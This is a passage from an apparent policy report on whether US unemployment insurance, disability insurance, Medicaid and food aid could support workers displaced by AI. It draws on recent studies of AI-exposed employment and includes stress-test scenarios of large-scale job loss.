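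Together the accounts held $75.3 billion, about what regular state benefits cost in fiscal 2009, when wages were much lower. But one state cannot spend another's reserves. Oregon had $7 billion, while Texas, with a far larger workforce, had $382 million. Texas could have paid recession-level benefits for about two weeks (a multiple of 0.04), and New York for about three. California had almost nothing in its account and owed the federal government $21.4 billion.

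California is in debt partly because it taxes so little of each salary. Employers there pay state UI tax on the first $7,000 of a worker's annual pay, at up to 6.2 percent, or $434 a year. Covering one full claim by the software worker would take 27 years of that tax. Washington taxes the first $78,200 at up to 5.4 percent, or about $4,220 a year, so seven years would cover her much larger claim there.

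Low benefits also make a fund look healthy. Mississippi meets the standard with a multiple of 1.24, and North Carolina, which pays at most $350 a week for 12 weeks, has 1.29, while Washington has 0.60.

A state that runs short has to borrow, and after the pandemic layoffs Texas owed as much as $6.9 billion. California still has not repaid its loan, so employers there paid a federal UI tax of $126 per worker for 2025 instead of the usual $42, and the tax for 2026 could reach $413 if an additional penalty applies. The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) projects that states will still owe $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal 2031, so California may well enter the next recession in debt.

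### A smaller disability program with money in the bank

Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) has the opposite problem from UI. Its finances are sound, but few displaced office workers could get in.

In July 2026, 6.99 million disabled workers received disability benefits averaging $1,635 a month, according to the Social Security Administration's *Monthly Statistical Snapshot, July 2026* (2026). The number of recipients had peaked at 8.95 million at the end of 2014. People filed 1.94 million applications in 2024, a third fewer than in 2010, according to the agency's *Disabled worker beneficiary statistics by calendar year, quarter, and month*.

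The government made 633,307 new disability insurance awards in 2025, according to the Social Security Administration's *Annual Statistical Supplement, 2026* (2026). Nearly three-quarters went to people aged 50 or over, and 8 percent went to people in their thirties. *Social Security Disability Insurance* (2026), from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), puts the total at 696,000. In February, CBO expected the rolls to grow to 7.27 million by the end of 2026, but they were still shrinking in the summer.

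The program's trustees expect the decline to reverse. From 2016 through 2025, an average of 3.6 out of every 1,000 insured workers not already on SSDI won benefits each year. *The Long-Range Disability Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (Social Security Administration, 2026) projects a temporary peak in 2029, followed by a long-run rate of 4.6 per 1,000. In 2018 the trustees assumed a long-run rate of 5.4, but they have since lowered it several times because awards kept falling.

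*Why Does Disability Insurance Enrollment Increase During Recessions?* estimates that between 1995 and 2019, disability insurance awards rose 4.1 percent for each percentage-point increase in unemployment. At the 2025 level of awards, that would be about 26,000 extra awards a year for each point.

Even with the higher award rate, the trustees project that the disability fund will last at least 75 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026). But the retirement fund will run out in 2032, and benefits would then fall automatically by 22 percent, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026).

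The 52-year-old will turn 62 in 2036, four years after that date. Claiming at 62 already reduces his monthly benefit by 30 percent. If Congress did nothing and the 22 percent cut still applied, he would receive about 55 percent of the full amount (0.70 × 0.78). Congress has never let such a cut happen, but he cannot count on it to prevent this one.

### Why enrollment rose and then fell

Whether SSDI could grow again depends on why it shrank. In *Explaining the Historical Rise and Recent Decline in Social Security Disability Insurance*, Deshpande, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) followed people in a 10 percent sample of Social Security records from application to award or denial, and then to the end of any benefits. They separated changes in the makeup of the population from changes in how people of the same age, sex and earnings level used the program.

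NBER's *Accounting for the Rise and Fall of Disability Insurance Enrollment* (2026), a summary of the paper, attributes about 55 percent of the growth in enrollment during the 1990s and 2000s to higher rates of entry, another 25 percent to people staying on longer, and the remaining 20 percent to changes in the population. Low-skilled women accounted for a disproportionate share of the extra entry, so displaced men were only part of the national growth. This does not contradict the evidence from closed mines and factories.

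Between 2010 and 2019, nearly all of the decline came from fewer people joining. Lower application rates explain 57 to 69 percent of the decline, and lower award rates explain 19 to 31 percent. Applications fell most among men, especially younger ones, whose job prospects had improved. Deshpande and colleagues estimate that better opportunities for less-skilled men account for 57 percent of the overall drop in applications and nearly all of the drop among men.

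They found little support for most other explanations, including stricter appeals judges, closed Social Security offices, better health, the opioid crisis and Medicaid expansion. Population aging should have increased applications. The trustees also credit the strong economy, along with easier access to health care and more flexible employers. The decline in applications might last through heavy layoffs if flexible work caused most of it, but applications would rise again as jobs disappeared if the cause was good jobs.

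Deshpande and colleagues make a stronger case, because they tested several explanations against individual records. The people who stopped applying also tended to have moderate to severe health conditions and recent work histories. They resemble Autor and Duggan's conditional applicants, who apply only if they lose their jobs. Many could probably qualify if a new wave of layoffs hit less-skilled men. The finding is much less useful for predicting what well-paid office workers would do.

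### Whether a displaced office worker would qualify

An SSDI examiner first checks whether the applicant's condition is severe enough to qualify automatically. If not, the examiner asks whether the applicant could still do a job held in the past five years. The examiner turns down anyone who could, even if no employer is hiring for that job.

The Supreme Court upheld this rule in *Barnhart v. Thomas* (2003). Pauline Thomas had been an elevator operator until her employer eliminated the job. The government found that she could still operate an elevator and denied her claim. She argued that such jobs had largely disappeared, but the Court ruled that the government did not have to consider this. A claims clerk replaced by software would be in the same position.

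Most desk workers would fail at this step, since a bad back rarely prevents someone from doing desk work. Age, education and skills count only if the applicant's health rules out the old desk job, for example if arthritis makes typing impossible.

At that point a 35-year-old would generally qualify only if he could not do even simple seated jobs, whatever they paid. The easier rules for older workers would help a 58-year-old limited to light or seated work, but only if he had no skills that carried over to another job of that kind. An experienced office worker may have such skills, so approval would be far from certain. The trustees' long-run award rates are 2.4 a year per 1,000 insured men aged 35 to 39 and 13.6 for those aged 55 to 59. The difference reflects both the easier rules and the worse health of older people.

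Mental health claims, a more likely route for office workers, have become harder to win. After the government retrained its appeals judges in 2008, award rates fell more for hard-to-verify conditions, including mental disorders, than for others.

A 2024 rule change could help some displaced workers who later become disabled. Examiners now consider only the jobs an applicant held in the past five years, down from 15. If a former clerk spends five years in a warehouse and then hurts his back, examiners can no longer deny his claim on the grounds that he could return to clerical work. The trustees expect the change to raise awards only slightly.

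A successful applicant who had earned $120,000 a year would also lose most of that income. The Congressional Budget Office puts the maximum benefit for a 50-year-old at $4,363 a month in 2026, which is 44 percent of a $10,000 monthly salary. That maximum is for people who have earned at least the taxable limit, now $184,500, throughout their careers, so the software worker would get less.

### Medicaid and food aid under the 2025 budget law

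Health coverage and food aid were meant for people who do not qualify for other programs. The 2025 budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, makes both harder to keep during a long period without work.

States must apply the law's Medicaid work requirement by January 1, 2027, though the federal government can give them until as late as the end of 2028. The rule covers adults aged 19 to 64 who qualify through the 2010 expansion. They must work, volunteer or attend a work program for 80 hours a month, study at least half time, or have a monthly income of at least $580, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage. The rule exempts parents of children aged 13 or younger and people with serious health problems, among others.

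The law has no general exemption for people who have been laid off and cannot find another job, and looking for work does not by itself satisfy the requirement. States must check new applicants' activity for at least the month before they apply, and must check current enrollees' activity at least every six months.

The 52-year-old's UI benefits would put him above the Medicaid income limit until they ended. If his state counted his final UI payments as income, he might then pass the first check. By the next check he would have neither income nor hours of work, and he would lose coverage unless he had volunteered or enrolled in training. A person who loses Medicaid for this reason cannot get the Marketplace tax credit instead.

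States can ask to excuse people in counties where unemployment is at least 8 percent or one and a half times the national rate, whichever is lower. The national rate was 4.3 percent in the spring of 2026, so a county would have qualified at about 6.5 percent. This could help people in a town that lost its only factory, but it would not help laid-off programmers in a large city where unemployment was still low.

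The law's changes to food aid (SNAP) took effect in 2025. Adults who are not working or training can get SNAP for only three months. That limit used to stop at age 54 and exempt parents of children under 18. It now applies through age 64, and to parents whose youngest child is 14 or older. A jobless 58-year-old now loses his food aid after three months unless he works or trains.

Months on UI do not count toward the limit, so a worker who used up 26 weeks of UI could get three more months of food aid, worth roughly $300 a month for a single person with no income. States could once lift the limit in areas with too few jobs, but most can now do so only where unemployment exceeds 10 percent. The national rate peaked at 10 percent in the Great Recession.

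The law also moves some of the cost to the states. Their share of administrative costs rises from half to three-quarters in October 2026. Starting a year later, states that make too many payment errors must cover 5 to 15 percent of the benefits. Food aid used to bring federal money into a state during a downturn at little cost to the state budget, but these changes will raise that cost.

The $120,000 software worker would have a different problem with health coverage, because her income could be too high for the Marketplace tax credit. If she lost her job at the end of June, she would already have earned $60,000 that year, and 26 weeks of UI would bring her income to $66,110 in Mississippi or $89,952 in Washington. Both are above the $63,840 limit for the 2027 credit, so she would pay the full premium in either state. If she were laid off at the end of March instead, her income in Washington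 would be $59,952, and she could get the credit if she found no other work that year.

### The channels then and now

The table lists the programs that paid more in places hit by Chinese imports. The second column repeats the estimated increase in annual payments per resident for each $1,000 of import exposure per worker. The third compares each program's reach in December 2026 with its reach in 2007, the last year the 2013 study covered.

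| Program | Increase after Chinese imports | Now | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical benefits | $18 | Wider, but narrower from January 2027 | Most states opened Medicaid to adults without children after 2010, and the Marketplace credit began in 2014. Work requirements will now remove some people who cannot find jobs. |
| Social Security retirement | $10 | Narrower | Claiming at 62 cuts the monthly benefit by 30 percent, compared with 25 percent in 2007. |
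| SSDI | $8 | Slightly narrower | The medical test is much the same, but judges approve fewer claims, especially for mental disorders. |
| Income assistance, including SNAP | $7 | Narrower | The three-month limit on food aid covers more people, and states can rarely lift it. |
| Education and training aid | $4 | Slightly wider | Since July 2026, federal Pell Grants can pay for job training courses as short as eight weeks. |
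| UI | $3 | Narrower | Every state offered at least 26 weeks in 2007, and 15 now offer fewer. |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | $0.23 | Gone | The program has taken no new workers since it lapsed in 2022. |

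## Who has lost work to AI so far, and how they differ from factory workers

How much these programs can help people who lose work to AI depends on who those people are. In late 2026, most Americans whose jobs AI could do still had those jobs. The clearest changes were that fewer young people worked in those jobs and that more college graduates claimed benefits in a few industries and places. Economists disagree about how much of either change AI caused.

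Nearly all of the evidence relies on AI exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or how often people already use AI for them. The score cannot show why a particular employer cut a job.

### Benefit claims in California

When Californians file for unemployment insurance (UI), they choose their last occupation from a list. California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) matches each answer to two scores for exposure to AI. One measures whether language models could at least halve the time a job's tasks take. The other measures how often people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for those tasks. Occupations with scores in the top quarter count as highly exposed, including customer service representatives and software developers. Truck drivers and nursing assistants score low.

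The tracker's first report, *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026), found no statewide surge in claims from AI-exposed occupations through May 2026. These occupations accounted for 27.8 percent of claims from 2017 to 2019 and 30.3 percent from 2023 to 2025, but the report found no statistically significant increase in their share.

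College graduates were an exception. In November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, about 13,000 people a month with a bachelor's degree filed claims after losing high-exposure jobs. The number passed 22,000 in July 2023 and was still about 16,000 in May 2026. High-exposure claims also rose by more than half in the San Francisco Bay Area and stayed high, as they did in professional services, a sector that employs many software developers.

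AI probably did not cause the peak, which came only eight months after ChatGPT's release. In the Bay Area, claimants' average exposure had started to rise several months before the release. Technology companies were also laying off people they had hired during the pandemic, and interest rates were high. These factors explain the claims of 2025 and 2026 less well, so Hyman and colleagues suspect that AI has begun to contribute.

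The latest figures, for October 2026, still show no surge in high-exposure claims. The seasonally adjusted three-month average fell from about 50,500 to 49,800 a month on the first score and from about 65,800 to 64,500 on the second. Both changes were within the usual range.

The tracker would probably detect a wave of large AI layoffs. The researchers tested it on six large employers that had publicly blamed AI for mass layoffs in 2024 and 2025. Claims from their workers jumped in the week of the layoffs, mostly from people in high-exposure jobs. About 58 percent of the workers filed within ten weeks, whereas about a quarter of all unemployed people applied for UI in 2022. That supports the earlier expectation that laid-off office workers would claim more often than average, although people who lose their jobs one at a time may be less likely to file than those in a well-publicized mass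 layoff.

Unemployment insurance claims omit people who find work quickly, leave the labor force or do not know about the program. They also omit freelancers, whom regular unemployment insurance does not cover, and graduates who have not yet been hired. The tracker shows no disproportionate rise in claims from young people in exposed jobs, but this is weak evidence about their prospects because many have not earned enough to qualify.

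Employers' statements suggest that AI layoffs have been few. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs count of 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The October figure was around 1,200. These counts are unreliable because a company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway or replace people with software without announcing it.

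### Young workers whom employers did not hire

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at its client firms. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so there was no general collapse in exposed jobs.

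Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by 10 percent in the other three. If their employment in exposed jobs had kept pace, it would have been 1.10 times its starting level, but it was only 0.89 times that level:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19 percent

The same calculation gave 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

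The shortfall is large for workers aged 22 to 25 but small for the whole workforce. This age group held 7.4 percent of the jobs in a similar ADP sample in November 2022, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, and about 57 percent of that group worked in occupations more exposed to AI. The missing jobs therefore equal about 9 of every 1,000 jobs in the sample. Some of the young people affected found work in other occupations.

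The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers quit or were laid off from exposed jobs fell at least as much as it did in less exposed jobs. Base pay has not adjusted in the same way. But after the rise in Chinese imports, lower pay among people who still had jobs accounted for about a third of lost wages, and no program replaced that lost pay.

Office employment as a whole shows a similar pattern. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers who made the estimate attribute the gap to people who were never hired, but caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom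 may explain part of it.

### Whether AI is the cause

Interest rates are the main rival explanation. A review by Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes research in which job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release and as rates were rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. Employment of young workers had fallen 17.9 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and the adjustment reduced that difference only to 17.8 points. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked.

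Differences in education cast more doubt on AI as the cause. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts the difference to 9.1 points, and adding controls for interest rates and remote work leaves 8.0 points, which could be due to chance. Employers may want fewer graduates of every kind. But because AI is best at work that graduates do, the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which a general slump in graduate hiring would not explain.

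Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, with no similar pattern in occupations where they mostly work alongside it. This is what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

More recent data also suggest that AI accounts for only part of the job losses. In the year before the dashboard's October 2026 update, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 5.4 percent among young women and 3.1 percent among young men. In the least exposed occupations, it grew by 1.1 percent among young men but fell by 3.6 percent among young women. Much of the decline among young women in the most exposed occupations therefore probably had other causes.

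### Studies that find no effect on unemployment

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant increase in graduate unemployment in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. New graduates enter the job market in those months, so unemployment among them should have risen if employers were turning away large numbers. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively searching for one added nearly 2 percentage points to the unemployment rate, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either.

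Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in March 2026 with a new exposure measure, which counts tasks that language models could speed up and that people already use Claude for at work. Tasks that Claude performs on its own count fully, and tasks it helps with count half. Unemployment in the most exposed quarter of jobs had not risen measurably more than in jobs with no exposure. People aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14 percent lower than in 2022, a drop that was barely statistically significant.

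An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear effect of AI on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Hyman and colleagues cite Danish records in which firms that adopted AI did not significantly change their employment.

These findings are compatible with the payroll data. A graduate who cannot get a programming job may take one in a shop or return to college, and would not count as unemployed in either case. Fairlie and Wu's sample also excludes anyone still in school. Fairlie and Wu and Anthropic all used a national household survey, which covers far fewer people than ADP's records. Anthropic estimates that it could detect a rise in unemployment of about 1 percentage point in exposed jobs, so it could miss a smaller rise.

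Some new graduates are struggling to find work. SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6 percent in early 2026. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reports that computer science graduates faced a job market as hard as in a major recession.

### How quickly the evidence could go out of date

AI improved while economists were collecting these data. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in working time for a skilled person, for a model to complete it half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length had been about an hour in March 2025, mostly on software tasks, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours in a newer,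 harder set.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best system scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. If clients replace freelancers with AI on such projects, the lost work will not appear in unemployment insurance claims.

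Many of these studies also use exposure scores that reflect what language models could do in early 2023. Jobs that have become vulnerable since then may still count as less exposed. Losses in those jobs would narrow the measured gap between more and less exposed jobs and make AI's effect look smaller than it is.

### How exposed workers differ from factory workers

Chinese imports reduced employment most among people who had never attended college. Workers exposed to AI have more education on average, but many do not have a degree. The table shows the education of Californians who claimed unemployment insurance from 2023 to 2025, grouped by how exposed their last job was to AI.

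| Education | Low exposure | Moderate exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 67 percent | 45 percent | 23 percent |
| Some college | 23 percent | 31 percent | 28 percent |
| Bachelor's degree | 6 percent | 16 percent | 32 percent |
| Master's degree or doctorate | 1 percent | 5 percent | 14 percent |
| Unknown | 3 percent | 4 percent | 3 percent |

Workers with more education are more likely to apply for UI and therefore to get it, but they have a harder time qualifying for Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) because examiners may decide that their skills would transfer to another desk job.

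Workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs also earned 47 percent more on average than those with no exposure just before ChatGPT's release, according to Anthropic. Higher pay makes it easier to meet the earnings test for UI, but because benefits are capped, UI replaces a smaller share of a high salary. Higher pay can also disqualify workers from the Marketplace tax credit for health insurance in the year of the layoff.

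None of these studies measures savings. Well-paid workers have usually had more chance to save, so many could search longer for a good job or retire early, as many men in their late fifties did in places where robots spread. A new graduate may have student debt and no savings. Savings do not affect UI, SSDI or expanded Medicaid, but they can disqualify people from Supplemental Security Income and, in some states, from food aid.

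So far, the two groups differ most in age. Among people aged 50 to 64 in places hit by imports, most of the fall in employment came from people who stopped looking for work, and some could turn to SSDI or early Social Security. Workers exposed to AI are older on average than unexposed ones, but the clearest losses have been among people in their early twenties. A 23-year-old who has never held a steady job is not strictly a displaced worker, because he had no job to lose. He usually cannot get UI or SSDI, and he must wait 39 years for Social Security.

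He may be able to stay on a parent's health plan until he turns 26. He could also turn to food aid and, if his state expanded it, Medicaid, but work requirements will limit both from January 2027. His family would probably be his main support, as it was for many younger men who left the labor force in places where robots spread.

Office workers are also less likely to meet SSDI's health requirements. Desk work causes fewer of the injuries that led miners and factory workers to claim disability benefits, and an office worker with a bad back would rarely qualify.

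Import competition was concentrated in certain commuting zones. Claims from workers exposed to AI have risen most in the Bay Area, but every large city has customer service and office staff. If AI layoffs spread across a whole state, they could raise its unemployment rate enough to start Extended Benefits, which the closure of one factory rarely does. If unemployment rose across the country, the exemption from Medicaid work requirements for counties with high unemployment would be harder to get, because it can depend on how far a county's rate is above the national rate.

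### Clerical staff and the difficulty of changing occupation

In Pennsylvania in the 1980s, displaced factory workers lost far more of their earnings when they had to leave manufacturing. Whether office workers can adapt more easily depends on what they do. A software developer can look for work in many industries, but an experienced data entry clerk may have no similar job to move to if companies everywhere automate data entry.

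*Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey study (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), examines which jobs are likely to decline over the next decade because of AI, other automation and broader trends. It estimates that more than 70 percent of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, mainly office support, retail and transport. Only about one in seven of the affected workers could move into a growing job with little or no retraining, and about 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential or certificate.

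These projections and Anthropic's finding that exposed workers are well paid can both be true, because McKinsey counts all kinds of automation and a job can be highly exposed without shrinking. AI may help a financial analyst do more work while it replaces a clerk. Anthropic finds that people use Claude for 67 percent of data entry clerks' tasks. Women are likely to bear more of this risk. In the ADP sample, 65 percent of women work in the two most exposed groups of occupations, compared with about half of men.

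The need for retraining makes the loss of TAA more serious, although the program never covered jobs lost to software. Pell Grants now pay for some short courses, and a clerk is more likely than a software developer to have an income low enough to qualify. UI could support her while she looks for work, but researchers do not yet know how long workers exposed to AI stay on benefits or whether UI is enough. California Policy Lab's *AI and the Future of Work* project is studying both questions but has not published results.

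A 55-year-old clerk who earns $42,000 could have the disadvantages of both groups. In most states, UI would replace half her pay for up to 26 weeks, as it would for a factory worker with the same wage. After that, if arthritis in her knees ruled out physical work, SSDI examiners would probably find that she could still do her old desk job, even if software had replaced it. A factory worker of her age with the same condition and no skills for desk work could qualify. The clerk is also less likely than a software developer to have enough savings to last until she can claim Social Security at 62.

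## Whether the same programs could carry faster and broader job loss

So far, AI has displaced too few workers to strain unemployment insurance (UI) or Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI). How well the programs would handle larger losses depends on how many jobs disappear, how quickly, and whether new ones appear. Nobody can predict these things with confidence, so economists and officials have published scenarios instead.

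### Three scenarios

The most detailed estimates come from Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* They started from the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) 30-year projections and estimated how AI would change the federal budget if Congress did nothing. CBO already assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. The table shows three of the paper's four scenarios, all of which assume that AI will add more than that.

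| Scenario | Extra productivity growth | Effect on workers | Who gets the extra income | Federal debt after 30 years, relative to CBO's projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual gains | 0.5 points a year | No job losses | Everyone, in proportion to income | Lower by 39 percent of GDP |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points a year | Within a decade, unemployment rises 1 point and labor force participation falls 1 point | The richest fifth | Lower by 49 percent of GDP |
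| Lasting loss of demand for labor | 1 point a year | Over 30 years, unemployment rises 2 points and participation falls 4 points | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | Lower by 49 percent of GDP |

The gradual scenario resembles one that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described in a February speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr 2026). In that scenario, some occupations disappear, but companies adopt AI slowly enough for most workers to retrain or find other jobs. Barr thought the evidence so far fitted this scenario best. He also described a scenario in which AI stops improving or investment in it collapses. The main danger then would be a financial crisis, and UI is at least designed for the recession that might follow.

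In the second scenario, AI might replace call-center workers first and some kinds of lawyers later. New jobs appear, but many displaced workers lack the skills for them. At any time, about 3 million people would be out of work because of AI, compared with the 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing job losses that the paper attributes to Chinese imports between 2000 and 2007.

In the third scenario, the economy is 35 percent larger after 30 years, but 6 percent fewer people work. Barr's version, a "jobless boom," happens much faster. Layoffs soar, and many people can't find an employer who wants to hire them. Anthropic (2026), which sells AI, describes a similar extreme in its *Economic Policy Framework*, with unemployment above its historical peaks and output at record levels. In that scenario, retraining may not restore full employment because AI can do most of the work people would retrain for.

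Economists consider rapid change possible but unlikely. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked 69 economists and several other groups what would happen under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow case, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid case, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, including the work of paralegals and clerical staff.

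The economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance, according to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute. If progress was rapid, they expected labor force participation to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 59.1 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050. They attributed about half of the fall by 2050, or 10 million jobs, to AI. They forecast an unemployment rate of only 6 percent, which implies that most people without work would have stopped looking for it.

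The survey closed in February 2026. In November 2026, METR reported that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours with a 50% success rate. Those tasks are much longer than the one-day software jobs in the slow case, so the economists might now consider rapid progress more likely. But they disagreed mostly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and better models alone do not resolve that.

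Even the worst of these scenarios, a loss of 6 percent of 160 million jobs over 30 years, would mean about 320,000 fewer jobs a year. Roughly 1.1 million Americans a year already lose a job they have held for at least three years. The first figure is a net loss, so it leaves out people who lose one job and find another, and there could be many more of them. Still, existing programs could probably handle an additional 320,000 job losses a year.

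Jobs could also disappear much faster. Karger and colleagues note that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested AI could raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within five years.

### A stress test for unemployment insurance

Suppose that AI eliminates 1, 5 or 10 percent of American jobs at an even pace over two years, and that UI keeps its present rules. The cost of regular benefits would be:

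cost of UI = people displaced × share who receive UI × weekly benefit × weeks

The share who receive UI is the hardest number to choose. About 14 percent of all unemployed people received it in 2022, but that group includes many who had no recent job. At the six companies that blamed AI for mass layoffs in California, 58 percent of workers filed a claim within ten weeks. The test uses 58 percent and assumes that the state approves every claim. It also uses the $481 a week that half pay would give the 52-year-old in the earlier example, and 26 weeks of benefits. With 5 percent of jobs lost, the calculation is:

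8 million × 0.58 × $481 × 26 = $58 billion

| | 1 percent of jobs | 5 percent of jobs | 10 percent of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People displaced | 1.6 million | 8 million | 16 million |
| Unemployment rate if none find work and all keep looking | About 5 percent | About 9 percent | About 14 percent |
| Cost of UI if 58 percent receive it | $12 billion | $58 billion | $116 billion |
| Cost of UI if everyone receives it | $20 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
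| Extra people on UI at one time, if 58 percent receive it | 230,000 | 1.2 million | 2.3 million |

These costs are in addition to those of ordinary claims, which state taxes already cover. The estimates are probably somewhat high, because some workers would find jobs within 26 weeks and some states stop paying sooner. But they leave out the waiters and shop assistants who would lose work when displaced workers spent less.

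State unemployment insurance accounts held $75.3 billion at the start of 2026. In theory, that would cover the loss of 5 percent of jobs, but a loss of 10 percent would leave a shortfall of $41 billion. States owed about the same amount, $40.2 billion, at the end of 2010.

Many states would run short much earlier because they cannot use one another's reserves. Texas has about 9 percent of the country's jobs, so even the smallest loss would cost it roughly $1 billion, but its account held $382 million. California has more than a tenth of the jobs, has no real reserves and already owes $21.4 billion. If 5 percent of jobs disappeared, it would have to borrow about $6 billion more.

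These numbers are small compared with the pandemic's. UI programs paid about $900 billion between April 2020 and May 2023, nearly eight times the cost of a 10 percent job loss in this test. States reported more than 30 million continuing claims in June 2020, though they counted some people more than once. The test adds at most 2.3 million claimants at a time because it spreads the losses over two years and each claim ends after six months. If all 16 million people lost their jobs in the same week, about 9 million would claim at once.

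States could probably process the claims, and the federal government could lend states the money to pay them, but the workers would be less well protected. If none of them found a job within a year, 58 percent would receive UI, which would replace half their pay for half the year. That comes to about 15 percent of the wages lost by all the workers.

### When benefits end before people find work

At the end of the two years, 6 million of the 8 million people displaced in the middle case would have lost their jobs more than 26 weeks earlier. Two-thirds of long-tenured workers displaced between 2023 and 2025 had jobs again by January 2026. At that rate, 2 million of the 6 million would have neither a job nor regular UI. If only half had found work, the number would be 3 million.

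Extended Benefits, the program that adds weeks automatically, might not start. Every state must pay the extra weeks when UI claimants reach 5 percent of the insured workforce and that share is well above its recent level. About 2 million people claim in ordinary times, and even if 10 percent of jobs disappeared, the total would reach only about 4.3 million, well short of the roughly 7.5 million that 5 percent represents nationally. People who have used up their regular benefits no longer count toward this trigger, so a steady flow of layoffs can leave millions of people without benefits and never trigger Extended Benefits.

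Some states have adopted a trigger based on total unemployment, which allows 20 extra weeks of benefits at 8 percent. In the middle case, unemployment would reach about 9 percent if everyone kept looking for work, which would be enough to meet this trigger. But after the rise in Chinese imports, about five of every seven people who lost employment stopped looking. If the same share of the 8 million did so, the official unemployment rate would be only about 5.8 percent, and this trigger would not be met either.

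The unemployment rate would then be a poor guide to how much help people needed. Anthropic's framework uses it as the main signal, with one set of policies for a rate of around 5 percent and another for around 10 percent, though Anthropic also recommends watching labor force participation and wages. Judged by the unemployment rate alone, a loss of 8 million jobs could look much like the framework's mildest stage.

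Longer benefits would help, but they are a limited response to lasting job losses. Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that unemployed people search harder and accept lower wages as their benefits near an end, so more weeks of benefits could delay some people's return to work. UI also pays nothing once a worker takes a lower-paid job. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping displacement would also require other responses.

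### Disability insurance at the rate of the 2000s

In places exposed to Chinese imports, about one person joined SSDI for every ten who lost employment. The table applies that rate to the same job losses. Its last row uses the Great Recession estimate that each extra recipient costs about $240,000 over a lifetime, including Medicare.

| | 1 percent of jobs | 5 percent of jobs | 10 percent of jobs |
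|---|---|---|---|
| New SSDI recipients | 160,000 | 800,000 | 1.6 million |
| Share of the 633,307 awards made in 2025 | 25 percent | 126 percent | 253 percent |
| Lifetime cost | $38 billion | $192 billion | $384 billion |

On these figures, SSDI would eventually cost more than three times as much as regular UI. SSDI would also need far more staff. The government approved about 42 percent of the extra applications in the Great Recession. At that rate, 800,000 awards would require about 1.9 million more applicants, as many as applied in all of 2024. Many would wait months or years for a decision, and much of the cost would therefore come after the two years of job losses.

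The estimate of 800,000 is very uncertain, even for workers like those of the 2000s. The 95 percent range around the original rate is 3 to 17 percent, which gives 240,000 to 1.4 million people. The Great Recession added about one recipient for every 20 jobs lost, and that rate would give 400,000.

The one-in-ten rate also applies to a lasting fall in employment, not to the number of people laid off. If two-thirds of the 8 million found new jobs, employment would fall by about 2.7 million, and there would be about 270,000 new recipients at that rate. This estimate is more reasonable for the scenario in which new jobs follow.

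Job losses from AI would probably put fewer people on SSDI than equal job losses from imports did, because office workers and young people are less likely to qualify.

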